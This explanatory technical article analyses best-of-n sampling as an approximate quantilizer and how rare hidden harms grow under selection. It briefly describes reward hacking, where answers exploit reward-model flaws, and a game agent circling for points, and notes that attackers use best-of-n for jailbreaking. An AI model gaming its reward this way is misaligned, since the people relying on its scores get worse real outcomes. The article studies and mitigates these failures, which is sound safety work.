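# Best-of-n sampling as an approximate quantilizer, and how repeated draws add up

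## What best-of-n sampling and quantilization are

Best-of-n sampling draws n candidates from a random source, scores each one and keeps the candidate with the highest score. Developers of language models use it to choose among answers, build training data and get working code. Quantilization is a related proposal from AI safety theory. A quantilizer ranks the possible outputs by score, then picks one at random from the top fraction, say the top 10%. Both methods fall between taking whatever the source produces and searching all possible outputs for the highest score. The reason to stop short of the highest score is that scores usually leave something out.

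Suppose the manager of a hospital emergency department wants a plan for shortening waiting times and asks a language model for several drafts, each of which comes out different. The *base distribution* is the set of probabilities with which the model produces each possible draft, before anyone selects among them. The manager can't try every plan on real patients, so the manager ranks the drafts by a *proxy score*, the average wait that a simulation predicts, where shorter is better. A plan's *true value* is how good it is by the standard the manager cares about, which includes whether patients get proper treatment. A few drafts might shorten the predicted wait in ways that injure people. A plan's *hidden cost* is the harm or loss that the proxy score leaves out. It is zero for a harmless plan and never negative.

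In the simplest model, true value is the proxy score minus the hidden cost. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, uses a more general version, in which performance is the sum of an explicit reward and an implicit one that the designer did not write down. Hidden cost covers the case where the implicit reward is never positive. Carey's examples show how large the implicit part can get. A program that learned to play the boat-racing game Coastrunners drove in a small circle to hit the same boost repeatedly and never finished the race. Simulated creatures that evolved to walk fast grew long legs and fell over. In both cases the score was an adequate rough guide to ordinary behaviour but useless at the extreme. *Overoptimization* is the general name for a fall in true value caused by too much selection on the proxy score.

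### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, proposed quantilizers as an alternative to the expected utility maximizer. An expected utility maximizer, the usual theoretical model of an ideal agent, takes whichever action has the highest expected score. Taylor posted about the idea in September 2015, according to the index page *Quantilization* on the forum LessWrong, and the paper followed at a workshop of the 2016 AAAI conference. Its abstract, which MIRI's *New paper* reproduces, gives the example of a maximizer that tries to win money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

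A *q-quantilizer* works as follows. Rank every possible output by proxy score. Starting from the best, go down the ranking until the outputs passed so far have a total probability of q under the base distribution. Then pick one of them at random, in proportion to its base probability. The "top fraction" is therefore a share of probability and has nothing to do with the number of distinct options. Say the model can produce only four plans, with base probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, and the proxy score ranks them in that order from worst to best. A 0.2-quantilizer keeps the last two, which together make up 20%, and returns them with probabilities of 75% and 25%. Each is now five times as likely as before, and the other two have vanished. (When the cut falls in the middle of an option, that option gets whatever probability is left over.)

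The number q sets how strongly the quantilizer favors high-scoring outputs. At q = 1, it samples from the whole base distribution. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer, returning only the top-scoring output among those the base distribution can produce. With the four plans above, a quantilizer with q of 0.05 or less always returns the 5% plan.

The protection comes entirely from the base distribution. MIRI gives the example of a system meant to reduce cancer rates. It could do this by increasing the rate of some other terminal illness, so that fewer people live long enough to get cancer, and this strategy might score highly under a badly specified goal. If the base distribution reflects what human planners do, the strategy has a tiny probability, and a quantilizer with a moderate q will rarely choose it. MIRI uses the same reasoning to answer an old objection to agents that settle for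 "good enough", which is that such an agent might build a maximizer to do the work. That is a good way to reach a modest target, but it is a bizarre thing for a human planner to do, so a quantilizer with a human-like base would seldom do it.

All this assumes a base distribution that deserves some trust. The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* requires that one could sample from it many times without ever getting a bad output, but notes that nobody knows how to write down such a distribution explicitly. The natural substitute is a model trained on human text and prompted for a good person's plan, but the model might instead produce the plan of someone who merely thinks they are good. Quantilization doesn't correct this, because Taylor's guarantee only limits harm relative to the base distribution. On average, a 0.1-quantilizer does at most ten times as much harm as the base distribution,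 however much that is.

### Best-of-n, step by step

The LessWrong page calls quantilizers more of a theoretical tool than a practical buildable design. Best-of-n, by contrast, takes a few lines of code. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the standard form:

1. Draw n candidates independently from the base distribution, all for the same prompt.
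2. Compute the proxy score of each.
3. Return the candidate with the highest score.

Ties for first place are commonly broken at random. With n = 1, the result is an ordinary draw. As n grows, the expected score rises and the output moves further from what the model would normally produce. Each candidate is compared with the other n − 1 rather than with a fixed threshold, so nobody has to list the possible outputs or work out where the top 10% begins. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* treats drawing several samples and returning the best one as the naive way to build a quantilizer. Best-of-10 behaves much like a 0.1-quantilizer, though the two are not identical.

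For language models, the proxy score usually comes from a *reward model*, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. According to *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026), that number may represent human preference or, in mathematics and coding, correctness. Each further candidate takes as much computation to generate as the one before and adds less to the expected score, so in practice n stays finite. *Whether or Where?* (2026) uses S for the proxy score and R for the true utility of a response. Best-of-n picks the response with the largest S without using R, and nothing in its three steps makes R rise with S. Its real worth is the average R of the responses it picks.

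The simplest use of best-of-n is reranking, in which the user sees only the winning answer. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, say best-of-n is widely used for this purpose but vulnerable to *reward hacking*, in which answers score highly by exploiting weaknesses in the reward model without being better. The size of n varies. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) tests reward models by having them choose among 8 to 128 answers to the same mathematics problem. In *StoryAlign* (2026), which is closer to the hospital manager's situation, Meta's open model Llama 3.1 wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and a reward model chose the best one for each premise. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the "Pro" tiers of commercial chat services, which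 spend extra computation on a query, often use related techniques.

Developers also use best-of-n selection to produce training data. In *rejection sampling*, they generate several responses per prompt, keep the highest-scoring ones and fine-tune the model on them. This changes the model, whereas plain best-of-n does not. Lambert describes rejection sampling as one of the most widely used and least documented methods in the field, and lists Meta's Llama 2 and an early Anthropic assistant among the systems that relied on it. The training data also depends on whether responses are selected separately for each prompt or from all prompts together. In Lambert's example, with five prompts and four responses to each, taking the best response per prompt gives one training example for every prompt, while taking the five best scores overall gives two for the third prompt and none for the fifth.

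The method was still in regular use in 2026. *C2* (2026) used two reward models to pick the best of 8 responses per prompt, then trained a copy of the small open model Qwen3-8B on each reward model's picks. The two runs differed only in the scores used to pick responses. The copy trained on picks from the paper's new reward model won 42.1% of its comparisons on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, against 39.9% for the other.

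Code can be scored differently, by running tests on it. A program scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, so choosing the best candidate amounts to trying until one passes. *Marathoner* (2026) ran AI agents on 53,000 tasks, kept only the 40,820 runs that passed every unit test, and trained a smaller model on them. A proof checker such as Lean can score mathematical proofs the same way. *Coverage* is the share of tasks for which at least one of k attempts is correct. A *false pass* is a defective candidate that the checker accepts, the pass/fail version of a hidden cost.

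Selection can also combine tests with a learned score. In its 2025 announcement of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model solved 77.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, without parallel attempts. Anthropic also published a figure of 82%. According to R&D World, the company got this higher figure by sampling several attempts in parallel, discarding those that broke the visible tests, and using an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. The 82% therefore reflects the selection rule as well as the model.

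Best-of-n sampling can be used with anyone's score, including an attacker's. Beirami and colleagues mention work that uses it for jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its own safety rules. In that case, the attacker draws the samples, and a high score means that the attack succeeded.

### Density ratio and KL divergence

Two quantities describe how far selection has moved the output away from the base distribution. Write p(y) for the probability of an output y under the base distribution and s(y) for its probability after selection. The *density ratio* of y is

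s(y) / p(y),

or how many times likelier y has become. Beirami and colleagues use an example with two outcomes that makes this easy to compute. A model gives one of two answers, each with probability 1/2, and the score prefers the second. Under best-of-2 the first answer survives only if both draws produce it, which happens with probability 1/4, so the second comes out with probability 3/4. The density ratios are 0.5 for the first answer and 1.5 for the second. However large n gets, the ratio of the second answer can never exceed 2, because its probability cannot exceed 1.

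For rare harms, the measure that matters is the largest density ratio over all outputs. If no output has become more than ten times likelier, no harmful output has either, even if nobody has thought of the harm. In the example with four plans, the 0.2-quantilizer had a largest ratio of 5, which is 1/q. Carey proves that the ratio never exceeds 1/q for any q-quantilizer.

*KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) is an average where the density ratio gives a maximum. Take the natural logarithm of the density ratio and average it over the outputs that selection actually produces:

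KL = Σ s(y) · ln[ s(y) / p(y) ].

KL divergence is measured here in *nats*. For best-of-2 in the example above, it is 0.75 × ln 1.5 + 0.25 × ln 0.5, or about 0.13 nats. If selection changes nothing, every ratio is 1, so every logarithm is 0 and so is the KL divergence. Researchers like to plot the gain in score against KL divergence because a small divergence implies that the model has largely kept its original abilities.

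A small KL divergence is weaker evidence about rare outputs. Suppose a selection rule raises the probability of one bad outcome from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The density ratio of that outcome is 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.014 nats, roughly a tenth of the figure for the two harmless answers, because 99% of the outputs are still good ones whose probability has hardly changed. An operator who watched only the average would see almost no change.

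### A rare harmful plan

In the emergency department example, one of the drafts the model can produce tells staff to turn away everyone who arrives once the waiting room is full. The average wait in the simulation falls sharply because the people who would have waited longest are never counted, so this plan gets the highest proxy score. Its probability under the base distribution is 1 in 100,000. If it has a hidden cost of 1 and every other plan has a hidden cost of 0, the expected hidden cost of a single unselected draft is 1/100,000, the same as the probability of the harmful plan.

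The example is deliberately unfavourable because the harmful plan scores high enough to win whenever it is among the candidates. A harmful plan with a low score would not be selected, and one with a middling score would seldom win. The manager can't tell from the scores that this plan is harmful, because they make it look unusually good.

When the manager draws n drafts once and keeps the best, the harmful plan becomes at most n times as likely as with a single draft. In practice, there is rarely only one selection. The manager may dislike the winner and run the whole procedure again, or want a separate plan for each of a dozen wards, and hundreds of other hospitals may be sending the same request to the same model with the same scoring rule. MIRI warned in its announcement that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The total risk depends on the *effective number of draws*,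 the number of candidates from which an outcome was in effect selected, counted over all calls, retries and users. Limiting n in any one call does not limit that number.

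## How close best-of-n comes to the top one-in-n

Best-of-10 and a 0.1-quantilizer can both make a high-scoring draft up to ten times as likely as it was under the base distribution, but they distribute the extra probability differently. If scores are continuous, so that no two drafts tie, we can calculate the difference exactly by replacing each draft's score with its *rank* u, the share of the base distribution that scores lower. A hospital plan with a rank of 0.93 scores higher than 93% of the plans the model would write.

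An ordinary draw is equally likely to have any rank between 0 and 1, however the scores are distributed. The base density is therefore 1 everywhere, so the density of a selected output's rank equals its density ratio.

### Two rank densities

The winner of best-of-n has a rank below u only if all n candidates do, which happens with probability u^n. The density is the derivative of that:

n · u^(n−1).

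Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, start from the same expression for best-of-n's density. A 1/n-quantilizer has density n on the top 1/n of ranks and 0 everywhere else. On a graph, the quantilizer's density is a rectangle, and best-of-n's is a curve that rises to the same height. With n = 10, the curve is at 0.02 at the median, 1.3 at a rank of 0.8, 3.9 at the edge of the top tenth, and 10 only at the top rank.

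Best-of-n misses the top 1/n when none of the n candidates falls in it. This happens with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, which is 25% for n = 2 and 34.9% for n = 10, and approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as n grows. This probability is also the *total variation distance* between best-of-n and the quantilizer, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of outputs. The difference is largest for the top 1/n, because the quantilizer's density is at least as high as that of best-of-n throughout that set and zero below it. By this measure the approximation is never very good, and it gets slightly worse as n increases.

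Most of the misses are near misses, though. With n = 10, the winner falls outside the top tenth about 35% of the time, but about 24 of those 35 percentage points are cases where it falls in the second-best tenth. Only about one winner in a thousand comes from the bottom half.

Best-of-n lands in the top share t of the base distribution with probability 1 − (1 − t)^n. The quantilizer lands there with probability nt, or with certainty once t reaches 1/n. By Bernoulli's inequality, (1 − t)^n is at least 1 − nt, so the quantilizer is at least as likely as best-of-n to land in any top slice, and therefore to beat any target rank.

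For very small slices, the two rules are almost the same. Best-of-10 lands in the top 1% with probability 9.6%, against 10% for the quantilizer. The harmful plan in the emergency department example, which has a base probability of 1 in 100,000, becomes ten times as likely under either rule, to within a small fraction of a percent. For rare harms, the largest density ratio is what matters, and it is practically equal under the two rules.

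*Whether or Where?* uses the same inequality to show how large n can get before a flaw in the scoring shows up. If two reward models are equally good except on the top share δ of ranks, the average true values of their best-of-n winners differ by at most nδ times the full range of true values. If the flaw affects only the top 0.1% of answers, best-of-10 picks an affected answer about 1% of the time, and best-of-1,000 does so about 63% of the time.

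| | Best-of-10 | 0.1-quantilizer | Best-of-100 | 0.01-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Probability of missing the top 1/n | 0.349 | 0 | 0.366 | 0 |
| Mean rank | 0.909 | 0.950 | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| KL divergence from the base (nats) | 1.40 | 2.30 | 3.62 | 4.61 |

The mean rank is n/(n + 1) for best-of-n and 1 − 1/(2n) for the quantilizer, so best-of-n falls short of a perfect rank by nearly twice as much on average. Matching the quantilizer's mean rank takes 2n − 1 draws. For example, best-of-19 matches the mean rank of a 0.1-quantilizer.

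With those extra draws, best-of-19 matches the quantilizer's mean rank, but it can make an output up to 19 times likelier than it is under the base distribution, while the quantilizer's limit is 10 times. On average, though, best-of-19 strays less from the base distribution, with a KL divergence of 2.00 nats compared with 2.30 for the quantilizer.

### The KL formula is an upper bound

The quantilizer's KL divergence is easy to find. Everything it can return has density ratio n, so the average logarithm is ln n. For best-of-n, the logarithm of the density ratio is ln n + (n − 1) ln u, and the average of ln u over the winners is −1/n. This gives

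KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which for large n is about one nat less than the quantilizer's figure.

Papers from 2020 onwards treated this formula as exact for language models. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is the two-answer model from the previous section. However large n gets, the most best-of-n can do is always return the better answer, which gives a KL divergence from the original model of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.40 nats at n = 10 and 3.62 at n = 100, and it keeps growing with n.

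The error comes from the assumption of continuous scores. A language model has a finite number of possible answers of any given length, and when one of them is common, several of the n draws will be copies of it. Beirami and colleagues give the exact probability that best-of-n returns an output y:

F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n,

where F(y) is the share of the base distribution that scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the share that scores strictly lower. Take the four plans from the previous section, whose base probabilities were 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. Best-of-5 returns them with probabilities of 3%, 30%, 45% and 23%, against 0%, 0%, 75% and 25% for the 0.2-quantilizer. The best plan has nearly the same chance either way, and best-of-5 falls outside the top fifth about a third of the time, as the continuous formula predicts.

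Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, derive the same probabilities by counting how many of the n draws are copies of the winner. They point out that only the order of the scores matters. Squaring or rescaling positive scores without changing their order produces the same winners, and the same is true of a quantilizer.

The formula overstates the divergence by an amount that depends on the probability of the most likely output. Beirami and colleagues show that if no output has a base probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, so the formula is nearly exact when n²δ is much smaller than 1. With n = 10 and δ = 1/100,000, the error is below 0.002 nats. A long hospital plan easily meets this condition, but a short factual answer may not. Beirami and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 9B model on a few hand-picked prompts, and for prompts such as "What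 is the capital of France?" the formula was already loose at about 20 draws. With L equally likely outputs, the true divergence stops growing at around n = L.

Beirami and colleagues also propose a better estimate, which uses the base probability ε of the selected answer. If the highest-scoring output has probability ε, it is selected whenever it appears, so its density ratio is (1 − (1 − ε)^n)/ε. This is close to n while nε is small and levels off at 1/ε once nε is large. The estimate applies the same reasoning to whichever answer is selected, and it never exceeds the standard formula. They conjecture that on average it is still an upper bound on the true divergence. They have no proof, but the conjecture held in tens of thousands of random numerical trials.

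Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves the bound using the data processing inequality, under which applying the same processing to two distributions can never make them easier to tell apart. Turning a rank into an output is one such process. It loses information when many ranks lead to the same output, which lowers the divergence. If every rank leads to a different output, no information is lost and the formula is exact.

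The same argument covers other measures of distance, including the Rényi divergences, a family with an adjustable order. At order 1 the Rényi divergence is the KL divergence, and as the order grows it approaches the logarithm of the largest density ratio. For best-of-10, Mroueh's bound is 1.40 nats at order 1 and 1.66 at order 2, and it approaches ln 10, or 2.30, as the order grows. For a 0.1-quantilizer the divergence is 2.30 at every order, because all its outputs have the same density ratio. The two rules are therefore most alike at high orders, where the divergence mainly reflects the worst case, the largest density ratio.

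### Win rate

Researchers often report a *win rate*, the probability that the selected output beats a fresh draw from the base distribution, with a tie counting as half a win. Beirami and colleagues prove that the win rate of best-of-n is at most n/(n + 1). If we draw n + 1 candidates, give n of them to best-of-n and use the remaining one as the opponent, each candidate is equally likely to be the best, so the opponent is the best with probability 1/(n + 1).

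With continuous scores, the win rate is exactly n/(n + 1), which is also the mean rank in the table. Ties lower the win rate by at most (n − 1)δ/2. In the two-answer example, the win rate never rises above 75%, because half the time the opponent is also the better answer.

This win rate uses the same score used to select the draft, so it doesn't measure true value. Even if a reward model gave every draft a random score, best-of-10 would still win 91% of the time by those scores. A win rate judged by people or by a separate model can fall as n rises.

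### Near-optimal, by one measure

Gui and colleagues looked for the selection rule with the highest win rate for a given KL divergence. That rule multiplies the base probability of each output by e^(cu), where u is the output's rank and c sets the strength. Best-of-n nearly matches its win rate. The shortfall is largest at n = 2, where it is less than one percentage point. At n = 10, the best possible win rate for 1.40 nats is 90.95%, and best-of-10 achieves 90.91%. In their published abstract, Gui and colleagues call best-of-n Pareto-optimal, meaning that no rule does better on win rate or KL divergence without doing worse on the other. This is true to within a rounding error for all but the smallest n.

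A low KL divergence doesn't guarantee that the rest of the model's behaviour is unchanged. Gui and colleagues trained copies of a small model, Pythia-2.8b, with their own method and several others. Some of the other methods nearly doubled the average response length at a win rate comparable to theirs, and the estimated KL divergence did not reflect the changes in length.

When the aim is a high average score rather than a high win rate, the standard benchmark is *KL-constrained reinforcement learning*, which trains a model to raise its average score while limiting its KL divergence from the original model. In theory, the best result multiplies each base probability by e^(β × score) for some strength β. Best-of-n generally gives a different distribution because it uses only the ranks of the scores, not their values.

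Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) showed in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* that the two rules agree exactly if and only if the score is ln u, up to a shift and a change of scale. The density n · u^(n−1) is proportional to e^((n−1) ln u), so best-of-n already has the required form with ln u in place of the score. Such scores have a maximum and become exponentially rarer further below it, a distribution that a reward model would produce only by chance.

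*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three outputs, which have base probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5% and scores of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. The average score from best-of-n stays clearly below the best achievable for its KL divergence until n is about 50. The paper proposes choosing among the n candidates at random, with weights that grow exponentially with the score, instead of always taking the top one.

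The disagreement per token shrinks as outputs get longer, at least in idealized models. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) assume that the model draws each of m tokens (word fragments) independently and that the total score is the sum of the tokens' scores. If n grows as e^(mδ), the KL divergence between best-of-n and the trained optimum, divided by m, tends to zero. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend this result to sequences in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones.

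These theorems require a very large number of draws. With 100 tokens and a modest allowance of 0.1 nats per token, n would be about 22,000. Mroueh has a bound for finite n with a factor of 1/√n, but another factor grows as the optimum weights the score more heavily, so the bound is weak at the values of n that people use. The numerical evidence is more encouraging. For random distributions over more than 1,000 outputs, Yang and colleagues found a divergence between the two rules of at most 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than 10 outputs, the divergence stayed below 0.5 nats.

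The comparison so far measures distance from the base distribution by KL divergence. On that measure, Beirami and colleagues find that best-of-n beats the quantilizer, which they study under another name. The quantilizer wins if the limit applies to the largest density ratio instead. If no output may become more than n times likelier than under the base distribution, the best policy for rank gives outputs n times their base probability, starting from the top, until the total reaches one. This policy is a 1/n-quantilizer. Sriraman and Block arrive at the same rule by penalizing any probability above M times the base. Their optimal policy is the base distribution restricted to its top 1/M, though they don't call it a quantilizer. An operator who worries about rare disasters has reason to prefer limiting the density ratio.

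### Getting closer to a quantilizer

The simplest improvement is to draw a larger number of candidates, m, keep the top k, and pick one of those at random. Sriraman and Block recommend this as a practical way to sample from their optimal policy.

The density ratio is at most m/k, even if the scores aren't continuous. An output with base probability p appears on average mp times among the m draws, so it appears at most mp times on average among the k finalists. A random pick from the k finalists therefore returns it with probability at most mp/k. Best-of-n is the case k = 1. If the manager draws 100 plans and picks at random from the best ten, no plan becomes more than ten times more likely, whereas picking the best of the 100 could make a plan up to 100 times more likely.

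The total variation distance from a true quantilizer also has an exact formula. Write q for k/m. The distance is (1 − q) times the probability that exactly k of the m draws land in the top share q of the base distribution. For q = 0.1 this gives:

| Draws (m) | Finalists (k) | Largest density ratio | Probability of missing the top tenth | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.349 | 0.909 |
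| 20 | 2 | 10 | 0.257 | 0.929 |
| 50 | 5 | 10 | 0.166 | 0.941 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 0.119 | 0.946 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 0.038 | 0.950 |

The distance shrinks roughly as 1/√k, so halving it takes four times as many draws. Sriraman and Block's upper bound of 1/m is too low. For the best 10 of 100, it gives 0.01, but the actual distance is 0.119. Their result on win rates still holds, because outputs that miss the top tenth mostly miss it narrowly. For example, the mean rank for 10 of 100 is within 0.005 of the quantilizer's 0.950.

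Another approach, which Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat, is to fix a threshold and accept the first draw that reaches it. If the threshold marks off exactly the top 1/n, the result is an exact 1/n-quantilizer, and it takes n draws on average, the same number as best-of-n. But best-of-n always stops after n draws. Best-of-10 misses the top tenth in 35% of cases, and those are the cases in which a threshold sampler would keep drawing. Because the threshold sampler's number of draws is random, accounting for repeated selection takes some extra care.

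In practice, the operator doesn't know where the top tenth begins and has to estimate it from calibration samples. *BOND* (2024), which trains a model to imitate best-of-n, estimates an answer's rank as the share of k fresh samples that score no higher, and found this very effective even with few samples. The method works well in the middle of the distribution, but it can't distinguish between answers that beat every calibration sample. They all get an estimated rank of 1, whether they are one in a hundred or one in a million.

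That blind spot becomes dangerous if the operator uses the highest calibration score as the threshold. If a share w of the base distribution lies above the threshold, an accepted draw has density ratio 1/w. With m calibration draws, w is usually about 1/m, but sometimes the best draw is exceptionally good and w is tiny. The probability density of w near zero is about m, and the integral of m/w down to zero is infinite, so the average density ratio at the very top has no limit.

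In the emergency department example, suppose the manager collects 10 calibration drafts and accepts the first later draft that scores at least as high as the best of them. The harmful plan, which has a probability of 1 in 100,000, becomes about 97 times more likely, compared with 10 times under best-of-10. If its probability were 1 in a million, the factor would be about 120, and each further tenfold drop would add another 23.

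A slightly lower threshold limits the density ratio again. Given the score of the (k + 1)th best of m draws, the k draws above it are ordinary samples from the part of the base distribution that beats that score. Picking one of them at random is therefore equivalent to waiting for a fresh draw that beats it, and the density ratio is at most m/k. For example, best-of-10 is equivalent to taking 10 calibration draws and accepting the first new draw that beats the second-best score. If the threshold is the best score instead, the density ratio has no upper limit.

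Even then, the limit of m/k applies only to the average over possible calibration samples. With the 11th-best of 100 scores as the threshold, the average ratio is at most 10, but about 1 calibration sample in 90 sets the threshold so high that the ratio for everything above it exceeds 20. These errors even out over time if a manager draws a new calibration sample for every plan, but a manager who sets the threshold once and reuses it for a year keeps the same error all year.

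## The cost guarantee for one selection and its limits

A badly placed threshold can multiply a rare risk without limit. Plain best-of-n needs no threshold, and its expected hidden cost is never more than n times that of a single ordinary draw. The proof takes two lines. Write c(y) for the hidden cost of an output y, and Y₁, …, Yₙ for the candidates. Costs are never negative, so the chosen candidate costs at most as much as all the candidates put together:

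c(chosen) ≤ c(Y₁) + … + c(Yₙ).

Each candidate, taken alone, is an ordinary draw Y from the base distribution, so averaging both sides gives

E[c(chosen)] ≤ n · E[c(Y)].

The proof doesn't use the score, so the bound would still hold if the manager of the emergency department ranked the drafts by length or left the choice to somebody who wants patients to come to harm. That person could pick the worst draft, but only from those the model wrote.

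The draws don't have to be independent either, because average costs add up even when the drafts depend on one another. Each draft only has to follow the base distribution when taken alone. A manager who asks for ten drafts in one conversation, each different from the earlier ones, may break this condition, because by the tenth draft the earlier drafts have used up the model's ordinary ideas. The bound is then the sum of the ten drafts' average costs, which could be much more than ten times the average cost of the first.

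For independent draws and a harmful output of base probability p, the probability that at least one of the n candidates is harmful is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

In the running example p is 1 in 100,000, so the probability that at least one of 100 drafts is harmful is 0.0009995, or about 1 in 1,000. The harmful plan is selected whenever it appears, so this is also the probability that the manager ends up with it. The simple bound np is almost the same, at 0.001, because harm is so rare. If the draws are dependent, the probability can range from p, when all the drafts are copies of one another, to np, when no batch contains more than one harmful draft.

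### Taylor's optimality theorem

A limit on expected cost that holds for every possible hidden cost is equivalent to a limit on the density ratio. If a rule made one output 11 times likelier and only that output carried a hidden cost, the expected cost would also rise 11-fold. Best-of-n's density ratio never exceeds n, so it raises the expected hidden cost at most n-fold.

Taylor's theorem follows from this equivalence. Any rule guaranteed to have at most n times the base cost, for every possible cost function, must keep every density ratio at or below n. The 1/n-quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score under that limit, so no rule with the same guarantee can score higher in expectation.

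Best-of-n has the same guarantee as a quantilizer that samples from the top 1/n, and it doesn't require finding the score threshold, but its average score is lower. If scores follow a normal distribution, the top tenth averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and the winner of best-of-10 averages 1.54. For the top hundredth and best-of-100, the figures are 2.67 and 2.51.

The guarantee also implies that selection can be too strict. Suppose the predicted waits have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and the harmful plan is as bad as adding 10,000 minutes to the average wait. An ordinary draft then has an average hidden cost of 0.1 minutes. A quantilizer that picks from the top tenth saves 17.5 minutes compared with an average draft and adds at most 1 minute of hidden cost, for a net gain of at least 16.5 minutes. Picking from the top 1/40 guarantees a net gain of 19.4 minutes, which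 is close to the best possible. At the top 1/100, the guaranteed gain falls to 16.7 minutes, and at the top 1/1,000, the hidden cost can reach 100 minutes, far more than the 33.7 saved. These figures assume the worst case, which occurs in this example because the harmful plan has the top score.

### When imitation or maximization has the better guarantee

Carey asks what happens when the unwritten part of the reward can be positive as well as negative. In this setting, a rule's guarantee is its average performance under the least favourable implicit reward, given that the average implicit reward under the base distribution is at least −k. The three candidates are the quantilizer, the imitator, which draws once from the base distribution, and the maximizer, which takes the output with the highest score. With n written for 1/q, the results are:

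| Implicit reward of any one output | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed average performance |
|---|---|---|
| At most c, with no lower limit | Quantilizer | Quantilizer's average score − nk − (n − 1)c |
| At least −c, with no upper limit | Maximizer or imitator | The larger of: highest score − c; base average score − k |
| No limit in either direction | Imitator | Base average score − k |

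Taylor's setting is the top row with c = 0. The extra term (n − 1)c is needed because small hidden benefits can offset a large harm in the average. Suppose every harmless plan has a hidden benefit of 1, and the harmful plan, which has probability 1 in 100,000, has a hidden cost of 99,999. The base average is zero, so a manager who looked only at averages would not notice the harm. A 0.1-quantilizer makes the harmful plan ten times as likely, which lowers the average implicit reward to −9.

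If harm has a limit but benefit has none, quantilizing is never better in the worst case than the better of the two extremes. Any rule is a mixture of the base distribution and something else, and the least favourable reward charges the full c to the something else. The guarantee is therefore at best a weighted average of what the imitator and the maximizer can promise. (As printed, Carey's theorem says that no rule can beat either guarantee. The proof supports only the weaker claim that no rule can beat the larger one, which is enough for the conclusion.)

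Any selection rule that departs from the base distribution makes some output more likely and another less likely. If the implicit reward has no limits, the first output could carry an enormous harm and the second a benefit that offsets it under the base distribution. The average reward under the base distribution then stays the same, but the average under the selection rule can be arbitrarily low.

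Carey also proves that a rule has no cost guarantee if it gives positive probability to an action that has zero probability under the base distribution. This affects methods that maximize a weighted sum of the score and a term for resembling human behaviour, because they tend to settle on a single action, and each action has a base probability of zero if there is a continuum of them.

A quantilizer can do well without a guarantee. In one of Carey's game experiments, a quantilizer clearly beat imitation where the theorems give no guarantee. The hospital's choice of row depends on whether the simulation mostly leaves out harms or leaves out benefits of similar size. A simulation of waiting times leaves out injuries, which suggests using the top row with a small c.

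### Conditions that can fail

The proof fails at its first line if hidden costs can be negative. Suppose the model writes two plans equally often, one with a hidden cost of 1 and the other with a hidden benefit of 1. The average hidden cost is zero, so the bound for best-of-n is also zero. But if the harmful plan scores higher, best-of-2 returns it three times out of four, for an average cost of 0.5. The manager could restore the guarantee by counting only harms. The base cost would then be 0.5 and the bound for best-of-2 would be 1, which rules nothing out because no plan costs more than 1. MIRI lists this among the weaknesses that Taylor found, saying that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

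The guarantee requires only that the hidden cost have a finite average. It does not require an upper limit on the cost of each action, contrary to one reader's comment on *Quantilizers and Generative Models*. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a forum post on quantilizing in problems with many steps, correctly states the assumption that the cost is unknown and never negative, and that its average under the base distribution has a known limit.

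The guarantee also offers little protection if the base distribution is untrustworthy, because it allows an expected cost up to n times that of the base distribution. For the guarantee to keep the risk of a harmful plan from best-of-100 below 1 in 1,000, the base risk has to be below 1 in 100,000. To rule out a higher base risk with 95% confidence, the manager would need about 300,000 drafts without a single harmful one, and somebody would have to recognize a harmful plan on reading it. A new prompt creates a new base distribution, so the manager would have to start testing again. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests one such change, asking the model to write as an extremely capable person, and concedes that this raises the odds of bad outcomes.

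The guarantee covers only the output that best-of-n returns, so scoring must not put the rejected candidates into effect. If the manager scored ten plans by trying each one on real patients for a week, the average total cost of the trials would be exactly ten times the base cost of a week's trial, whichever plan won, and using the winner afterwards would add more. A plan that injures patients and also lengthens the wait would never win, but its trial would already have done the harm. Code carries the same risk because operators usually score it by running it. If a program deletes files and then fails its tests, the files are still gone unless the operator ran it in an isolated copy of the system.

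The guarantee also does not cover a plan that the manager pieces together from several drafts, because the model might almost never write that combination itself.

### Why a small KL divergence gives no such protection

KL-constrained reinforcement learning puts no direct limit on the density ratio. Consider a policy (a rule for producing outputs) that follows the base distribution 99% of the time and otherwise takes one particular action, whose base probability is one in a billion. Its KL divergence is

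0.01 × ln(10,000,000) + 0.99 × ln 0.99 ≈ 0.15 nats.

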